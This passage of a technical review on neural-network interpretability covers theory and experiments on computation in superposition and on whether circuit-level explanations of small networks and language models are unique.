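Suppose there are 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and p is 0.1. On average a neuron reads ten inputs, ten neurons read any given pair, and only one reads any given triple. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true and everything else is false, the readings are on average:

| Pair | Right answer | Average reading | Source of the error |
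|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1.1 | Some of the neurons also read x₃ |
| x₁, x₄ | 0 | 0.2 | Some also read x₂ or x₃ |
| x₄, x₅ | 0 | 0.03 | A few also read two or more of the true inputs |

A threshold of 0.5 separates these averages easily. But with only about ten neurons per pair, individual readings vary, so some of the 291 pairs with one true input would probably cross the threshold by chance.

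More neurons reduce the error. For m inputs and d neurons, Hänni and his co-authors set p to log²m/√d. As d grows, the number of neurons that read a given pair stays at about log⁴m, while the number that read a given triple shrinks towards zero. The interference falls in proportion to 1/√d. If s is fixed, on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough. For large m, this is far fewer than the roughly m²/2 pairs.

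The theorem guarantees a saving only when the number of inputs, m, is large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million inputs. A million inputs have 500 billion pairs, so the network needs about a twentieth as many neurons as it would with one per pair, before we account for ε. For 100 inputs, the same formula gives 3.8 million neurons, far more than the 4,950 of the obvious solution. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether a small network can save neurons on this task.

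### Superposed inputs and deeper Boolean circuits

In a deep network, a layer's inputs may themselves be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this by first estimating each input from its direction, then applying the same random subsets. Both steps are linear, so one weight matrix can do them together. The estimates are noisy, and the layer now needs about √m/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, m^(2/3), which in the body of the paper belongs to deep Boolean circuits.)

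Other gates need little extra work, because they are sums of inputs and ANDs:

$$x \text{ OR } y = x + y - (x \text{ AND } y), \qquad x \text{ XOR } y = x + y - 2\,(x \text{ AND } y).$$

One layer of the network can therefore compute one layer of any Boolean circuit whose gates have two inputs. Stacking such layers is harder, because the interference from one layer enters the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and his co-authors insert a correction layer after each computing layer to make its slightly noisy 0s and 1s less noisy.

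A Boolean circuit with m gates per layer and L layers then becomes a network with 2L layers, each about m^(2/3)s² neurons wide. The network is correct on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s gates per layer are true. For a million gates per layer, m^(2/3) is 10,000, but if up to ten gates can be true at once, s² is 100 and the width is back to about a million neurons. Shi and his co-authors note that the proof is only a sketch with draft supporting material.

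This work requires a small error on every permitted input because a weaker requirement might not hold from one layer to the next. If a feature only has to be separable by a hyperplane, the gap between the inputs where it is true and those where it is false can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and his co-authors prove that there may then be no MLP layer that makes the AND of two such features separable.

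### How far neurons can be shared

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a lower limit by counting. They consider a fixed architecture whose parameters determine which m′ ANDs it computes and in what order. Two different lists of ANDs need different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to identify a list. The m′ outputs alone can appear in m′! orders, which takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If the network has a fixed number of n × n weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, n must be at least on the order of

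$$\sqrt{m' \log m'}.$$

Specifying one ordering of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs takes about 53,600 bits. A network with one square matrix of eight-bit weights would need at least 82 neurons to store that many bits. This lower bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network may be wrong on some inputs.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit. It has about √m′ log m′ neurons in a fixed number of layers and makes no errors when at most two inputs are true. The abstract instead gives √(m′ log m′), which would match the limit. If each input affects only a few outputs, the network sends both inputs of an AND to the same group of neurons, each of which computes ReLU(x + y − 1). Groups for different ANDs overlap. Inputs that affect many outputs need other techniques.

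| Task | Neurons, ignoring constants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features without computing anything | log m′ | Adler and Shavit |
| AND of all pairs of m inputs | log⁸m | Hänni and colleagues |
| The same with inputs in superposition | √m, times logarithmic factors | Hänni and colleagues |
| Any chosen list of m′ ANDs, inputs and outputs in superposition | enough: √m′ log m′ | Adler and Shavit |
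| The same | necessary: √(m′ log m′) | Adler and Shavit |

So n neurons can store exponentially many features but can compute only about n²/log n of them.

The second and third rows are consistent with this limit because they describe a different task. They appear to break it because all pairs of m inputs give m′ ≈ m²/2 outputs, so √m is only about the fourth root of m′. Universal AND is a single fixed task, so its parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. Reading the layer takes a different weighted sum for each pair, and the neuron count doesn't include those sums. Adler and Shavit require one architecture that can compute any list and output the results in a compressed form that the next layer can use. Their limit applies to the whole family of lists, and one particular list may need far fewer neurons.

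### The dense solution that training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained an MLP, usually with 1,000 hidden neurons, on universal AND with 100 inputs, exactly three of them true. A second layer of trained weights read out the AND of each pair of inputs. Inputs and outputs were not in superposition, so only the number of hidden neurons was limited.

Every neuron in the trained network read every input, rather than a small subset, and contributed to every output. The input weights took only two values, in a pattern that looked random. Typically, about three quarters of them were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25.

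For any two inputs, this divides the neurons into four classes. Class A gives both inputs the positive weight and class C gives both the negative one. Class B1 gives the positive weight only to the first input, and class B2 only to the second. With a bias of 0.05 and no other true inputs, the outputs are:

| Class | Neither input true | Only x₁ true | Only x₂ true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
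| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. Other true inputs add noise, but a network with 1,000 neurons has about 560 in class A, 190 in each of the B classes and 60 in class C, so the readout can average out much of this noise. The same solution appeared with far fewer neurons, though with more noise. Even with 4,950 neurons, training did not produce one neuron per pair of inputs. With ten or more true inputs, training more often found poor solutions, such as one that outputs about 0.4(x₁ + x₂).

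Newgas suggests two reasons why training produces the dense solution rather than the sparse one. First, the dense solution should be more accurate because it averages over many more neurons. In a rough calculation, the variance of the readings falls as s²/d in the dense solution and only as s/(√d log²m) in the sparse one. Second, weight decay favours many small weights over a few large ones.

The first reason may not apply to a network this small. For 1,000 neurons and three true inputs, Newgas's formulas give a variance of 0.094 for the dense solution and 0.027 for a sparse layer with p = 0.1, omitting a ReLU factor that Newgas assumes is the same for both. The sparse layer's interference is never negative, which also causes a systematic error, but a readout could correct part of it. Weight decay may therefore be the better explanation at this size. Newgas did not test the two reasons separately.

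### Random weights and readable XORs

Training the hidden layer matters little. When Newgas froze it at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. According to Newgas, the two-valued weights improve the loss only by a constant factor.

Hänni and colleagues had already proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. In a simple case, the layer has no biases and its weights are 1 or −1 at random. The AND of x₁ and x₂ is then the average output of the neurons that give the two inputs the same sign, minus the average output of those that give them opposite signs. If both inputs are true, the same-sign neurons receive 2 or −2 and output 1 on average after the ReLU, while the opposite-sign neurons receive 0 and output 0. If only one input is true, both groups average 0.5, so the difference is 0. Newgas's readout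 does the same, adding classes A and C and subtracting B1 and B2.

This may explain an observation about language models. Sam Marks reported in 2024 that linear probes could read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features, including pairs for which an XOR seemed useless. Newgas points out that the outputs of the four classes are linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them gives any function of two bits. With the values in the table above,

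$$x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2 = \tfrac{20}{3}\,\text{B1} + \tfrac{20}{3}\,\text{B2} - \tfrac{40}{3}\,\text{C}.$$

A network that mixes its features well enough to compute ANDs therefore makes XORs readable too, whether or not it uses them.

Marks worried that this could make probes unreliable. If x₂ is false throughout the training data, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ are identical there, and a probe for x₁ might learn the XOR instead. It would then give the wrong answer whenever x₂ is true. Newgas considers this unlikely because most training methods penalize large weights, and reading the XOR requires weights of up to 13.3, compared with at most 4 for x₁ alone.

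The explanation is plausible, but these experiments did not test it on a language model. As with belief states, a probe's accuracy on a trained network needs to be compared with its accuracy on an untrained one, because a wide enough random layer already makes every AND readable.

### A toy model whose gain came from its labels

In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a model that seemed to be a simple trained example of computation in superposition. Its 50 ReLU neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained model had a lower loss, apparently because it computed more than 50.

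Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the architecture. The model first places its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carries them past the neurons to the output. The directions are only nearly perpendicular, so a little of each input leaks into the other outputs, and the neurons can lower the loss by correcting the leaks. Bhagat and his co-authors showed that the model is equivalent to a plain MLP trained on the labels

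$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix M contains the corrections.

They then varied M. When they set it to zero, the network no longer beat the loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. Its advantage over that loss grew with the size of the entries in M up to about 0.03, then shrank. A network trained with mixed labels lost this advantage as soon as they switched its training to clean labels, so the mixing did not merely help training find a better way to compute the ReLUs. The neurons also worked mostly within the 50 or so most important directions of M.

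This is good evidence that the gain depends on the mixing, although Shi and his co-authors note that the loss curves come from single runs. It is less clear how the network uses the mixing. Bhagat and his co-authors built weights by hand from M alone, and these got below the loss of 0.0833 but did not match the trained network.

### Changing the loss

A later experiment did find computation in superposition in almost the same model. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and minimized the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Heimersheim also co-wrote the earlier critique. When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions perfectly and ignored the rest, but when trained on the fourth power, it computed all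 100 about equally well.

The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily than the square does. Suppose a network can either be exactly right on half the features and wrong by 1 on the others, or wrong by 0.75 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first option and 0.56 for the second, so squared error favours ignoring half the features. The average fourth power of the error is 0.5 for the first and 0.32 for the second, which favours sharing. Every exponent tested between 2.5 and 8 led to sharing.

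The network assigns each feature a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights average 0.34 for the neurons in its codeword and −0.02 for the others. If a single positive feature is active, only the neurons in its codeword fire, and the output layer approximately inverts the input weights to recover the feature's value. The outputs are about 19 percent too small, which reduces leakage into the outputs of inactive features.

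Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by placing the activations produced by one feature on the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for a network that ignores half the features. New codewords chosen to overlap as little as possible did equally well, so the particular choice of codewords doesn't seem to matter.

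These codewords resemble Hänni's random subsets much more than Newgas's dense weights do, although the task here is computing ReLUs rather than ANDs. The two experiments also differ in their loss and in the ratio of neurons to inputs (ten to one for Newgas, one to two here), and neither shows which difference matters. *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) reports similar sparse codes in a small network that has to identify which inputs are active, but does not fully explain the mechanism. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a hand-built network that recognizes valid pairs of first and last names, and finds that a trained network only partly uses the same mechanism.

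Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, also found that the loss makes a large difference. They trained 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons and measured the interference that remains under the best linear readout. The interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum after training with squared error, and almost exactly at the minimum after training with the fourth power of the error. But random codes of the same size also come within 0.05 percent of the minimum, so low interference alone doesn't show that a network has learned an efficient arrangement. Compared with untrained networks, those trained with the fourth power could have more features active before a linear readout may fail, by 42 percent at the smallest width and 18 percent at the largest.

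### Reading a formula from the signs of the weights

Adler and Shavit's construction sends both inputs of an AND to the same group of neurons. In a follow-up study, Adler and colleagues looked for such groups in trained networks. They called the idea feature channel coding, and the group of neurons is the feature's code. They found these codes mainly from the signs of the weights, without running the network.

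The main example is a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It learned a formula that is true if both inputs are true in at least one of eight pairs, such as (x₃, x₁₁) or (x₀, x₄). The weight matrix looks random until we put paired inputs next to each other and keep only the neurons with a positive output weight. The two columns of each pair are then almost identical. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights into neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons have negative biases, so each computes a soft version of AND.

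The codes overlap. Neuron 4 belongs to four of the eight pairs, and x₃ and x₄, which are not partners, share neurons 0 and 4. If x₃ and x₄ are both true, two neurons fire strongly, compared with six for a real pair. Neurons with negative output weights help to cancel this false signal. Neuron 3 has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, so it fires and pushes the output towards "false". Its weight from x₁₁, the partner of x₃, is negative, so it stays mostly inactive when x₃ and x₁₁ are both true.

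This pattern is regular enough to recover the formula from the first layer alone. Adler and his co-authors took the absolute values of the weights and matched each input with the input whose column correlated most closely with its own. The absolute values are needed because partners tend to have opposite signs in the neurons with negative output weights. The procedure recovered almost every pair if the network had seen enough training data to generalize well. It is much more direct than probing, but it relies on knowing that the formula consists of pairs.

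This example doesn't require superposition, since 16 neurons are more than enough for each of the eight pairs to have its own neuron. Adler and his co-authors suggest that training finds overlapping codes anyway because there are many more of them than non-overlapping codes.

A harder test used 32 inputs, clauses that were ANDs of four variables, and networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. At each size, training errors began when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. The networks shared neurons between clauses, but this did little to increase the number of clauses they could compute without errors. This may be partly because every false example in the training data made three of the four variables in some clause true.

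## A network that computes XOR and its thousands of valid explanations

Adler and colleagues could read a formula from a network's weights because they already knew that the formula consisted of pairs. Researchers usually stop at the first explanation that passes their tests, since a network of any useful size has too many candidates to check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to list the candidates and checked whether only one passes the usual tests. Their main example is an MLP that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, one output and 18 connections.

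### Subnetwork first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues tried two common ways to explain a network. One is to find a subnetwork that produces the behaviour by itself and then interpret its neurons. The other is to propose an algorithm and then look for where the network holds the algorithm's variables.

They searched for subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR correctly on all four possible inputs. They then listed the ways of reading each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates. Each subnetwork had an average of 535.8 valid readings, for a total of about 45,500.

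For the second approach, the researchers started with two candidate algorithms. XOR can be computed in many ways. For example, (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) and (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x) both compute it, but they use different intermediate values. The researchers searched for neurons that matched an algorithm's variables under interchange interventions, which are swaps that test whether a network and an algorithm respond alike to the same change. They found 159 perfect alignments.

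### One neuron, two gates

In another of their XOR networks, which had 59 perfect subnetworks, the same neuron is a NAND gate in one valid reading and a NOR gate in another. NAND is true unless both inputs are true, while NOR is true only if neither is. The two readings disagree whenever exactly one input is true.

A smaller network with hand-picked weights shows how this can happen. It has two hidden neurons:

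$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2 - x - y), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x + y - 0.5), \qquad \text{output} = 6 - 3h_1 - 4h_2.$$

| True inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output | First reading of h₁ and h₂ | Second reading of h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 | true, false | true, false |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | true, true | false, false |
| Both | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | false, true | false, true |

Each neuron takes three values but a gate outputs only two, so we must choose a cutoff. In the first reading, h₁ is true above 0.5 and h₂ is true above 0.25. This makes h₁ a NAND, h₂ an OR, and the output an AND of the two. In the second reading, the cutoffs are 1.5 and 1, which makes h₁ a NOR, h₂ an AND, and the output a NOR of the two. Both readings give the right answer on every input.

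In the first reading, h₁ and h₂ are never both false, so the output gate could also be one that is true whenever its inputs are equal. The same gate works in the second reading, where h₁ and h₂ are never both true. That makes four readings, or 16 if low activations can also count as true. Networks with six hidden neurons have many more such choices.

In this small network, interchange interventions can decide between the two readings in the table. For example, if we take h₁ from the input with no true values and h₂ from the input with two, the output is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, which counts as false. The first reading predicts true, because both neurons are true, and the second predicts false. Over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, the first reading predicts the output correctly for 6 and the second for all 16.

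In the trained network, however, all 159 alignments had already passed such a test, so it doesn't always leave a single explanation.

### What changes the number of explanations

Widening the hidden layers raised the median number of explanations from 38 to about 910,000 by one count, and from 8 to about 3,700 by another. The numbers from the subnetwork search are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tested only subnetworks that left out more than 30 percent of the components. The number of explanations fell when they trained one network to compute several gates at once. They also found competing explanations in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits.

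*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines when small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks have several equivalent subnetworks. Larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent subnetworks, and simpler tasks led to more of them. Both results agree with Méloux's. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

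Counting every working subnetwork may overstate the disagreement, since one that works with or without some idle connection counts twice. We could accept only minimal subnetworks, but there are several ways to define "minimal". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four, using a toy network that takes the XOR of five signals:

$$x_2, \quad x_1, \quad x_1, \quad x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \quad x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2.$$

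The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. If a removed signal counts as 0, the first signal alone gives x₂. The second and fourth together also give x₂, but neither does alone. When all five signals are present, removing any one changes the output, so a researcher who prunes one signal at a time would keep all five.

Requiring the smallest subnetwork leaves only one candidate in this network, but in other networks several may tie for smallest. The requirement also doesn't determine how to interpret the neurons that remain.

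### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

So far each variable has belonged to particular neurons. If a variable is spread over many neurons, researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that stand for the variable, convert the result back to the original coordinates, and run the rest of the network. Most researchers use linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them.

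Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
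- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for most practical cases. They prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They call the second and third the stronger assumptions, and note that at least one of them fails in some settings.

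The theorem is easier to understand if we think of the map as a lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input from them and return the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can translate the result into activations that make the network output the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn those activations into an output.

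Such maps can also be learned in practice. In one task, a three-layer MLP received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors matched in both pairs or differed in both. With linear maps, two of the three candidate algorithms aligned much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held their variables. With flexible maps, both algorithms aligned almost perfectly at every layer. Even with random weights, the network reached more than 80 percent accuracy under interchange. The third algorithm stayed at around 50 percent, which the researchers attribute to a map that was still too simple.

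They found the same problem in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, on a version of the name task that Sun and Toneva used to compare language models. Flexible maps aligned an algorithm with models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learned the task. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights.

When the researchers trained the map on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low. A map that works only for the names it was trained on has probably memorized them, so testing on new cases is a useful safeguard. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

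Restricting the maps to linear ones also avoids the trivial result. In the 410-million-parameter model, alignment with a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, as we would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher under interchange than the model did on the task, so they too may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

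### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people change it. By this standard, both readings of the hand-made network are good enough to predict its ordinary answers, but only the second is good enough to predict what happens if someone edits h₁. Gao and colleagues' account of bracket counting also does well, because it predicted mistakes on unusual lists and comments.

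The pragmatic reply is less satisfying if an explanation should describe what the network is doing. When exactly one input is true, h₁ is true under one reading and false under the other. A researcher who had found only the first reading would have no reason to doubt it.

Méloux and colleagues therefore also consider stricter criteria. One option is a stronger form of causal abstraction, the formal theory behind interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues describe a version by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern in which each variable must have its own neurons, with no overlap and no change of coordinates, and every intervention on the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network. This version rules out the codebook, but also any variable that shares neurons with another, as features in superposition do. Another option is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, as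 Palumbo and colleagues did with their axioms for the 2-SAT network.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

A network with seven neurons and four possible inputs may not be representative. An explanation can be tested on only four ordinary inputs, so a task with more inputs should rule out more wrong explanations. But a larger network also has far more subnetworks to consider as explanations.

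*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can have several subnetworks for the same task that overlap little and all reproduce its behaviour closely. Each connection contributes something to the vector that determines the model's answer. Thirty connections have about a billion subsets, and the contributions in many of these subsets must add up to nearly the same total. If the model's top answer scores clearly above the others, the small differences between these totals don't change the prediction. The theorem shows that these subnetworks exist, but not how often researchers will find them.

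In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested for alternatives in three pretrained language models with roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

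Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that switched the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

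These results show that redundancy also occurs in models that nobody built for the purpose, but they are only loosely comparable to Méloux's, because a subset can switch an answer without computing the correct answer. Part of the effect was also disruption, since activations from an unrelated question substantially weakened the original answer.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz showed that a group of neurons can look more meaningful than it is. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that the neurons held information about any particular city.

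*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether several subnetworks could be different views of a single mechanism, in which case it would matter less which one a researcher found. It varied seven choices that researchers could reasonably make differently, and the resulting subnetworks were not functionally interchangeable. However, an earlier study that it discusses had found structurally different subnetworks that performed the same computation.

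### Networks made of simple gates

Another approach is to train networks that have fewer valid interpretations. The hand-made XOR network was ambiguous because h₁ could take three values. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) train networks in which every neuron outputs either 1 (true) or −1 (false).

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sign. The researchers fix the sum of the squared weights at m, the number of inputs, and require the weighted sum to stay at least a set distance from zero. If n of the weights are equal in size and the rest are zero, each of the n weights has size √(m/n). When n is odd, at least one term remains after opposite terms cancel, so the sum's smallest possible distance from zero is √(m/n). If the required distance is √(m/3), n can be only 1 or 3.

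A neuron with one relevant input copies or negates it, while one with three outputs their majority value. If one of the three is always −1, the majority is the AND of the other two, and if it is always 1, the majority is their OR. Elser and Lal prove that the limit of three relevant inputs also holds for unequal weights, provided that every combination of the neuron's relevant inputs occurs in training.

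Gradient descent doesn't suit neurons with such abrupt outputs, so Elser and Lal give each neuron a separate copy of its weights and inputs for every training example. Their algorithm repeatedly compares two versions of the network, one in which every neuron follows its rule and one in which all the copies agree, and stops when a solution satisfies both requirements.

One test used data from random five-layer Boolean circuits that mapped 32-bit strings to other 32-bit strings. With at least 256 training examples, accuracy on new strings approached 100 percent. Ordinary MLPs trained by gradient descent on the same data showed no sign of reaching that accuracy.

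The weights in the first layer clustered around the values expected for copying and for simple gates. Weights in higher layers varied more, because some pairs of neurons in the original Boolean circuit always carried the same value. A later gate could use either neuron, or a mixture of both, without changing its output. Some ambiguity therefore remains even in networks made of simple gates. We can also reverse the signs of all the weights into and out of any hidden neuron without affecting the network's answers, which swaps that neuron's true and false values.

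### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they looked for the smallest subnetwork that could do the task. These subnetworks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

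The clearest example is a subnetwork that closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects an opening quote of either type, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The subnetwork has nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so researchers might be able to find such a mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

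When the researchers also removed these subnetworks and left the rest of each model intact, performance became much worse. This is good evidence that the rest of the model contains no complete alternative. It doesn't rule out an alternative that shares some of the same parts, or a different interpretation of the neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. But one weight can still contribute to several subnetworks in different ways.

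Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of what sparse models compute remain unexplained.

Gao and colleagues have therefore begun to use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned functions that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They translated the change linearly, so the translation was less able than Sutter's flexible maps to perform the computation itself. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.
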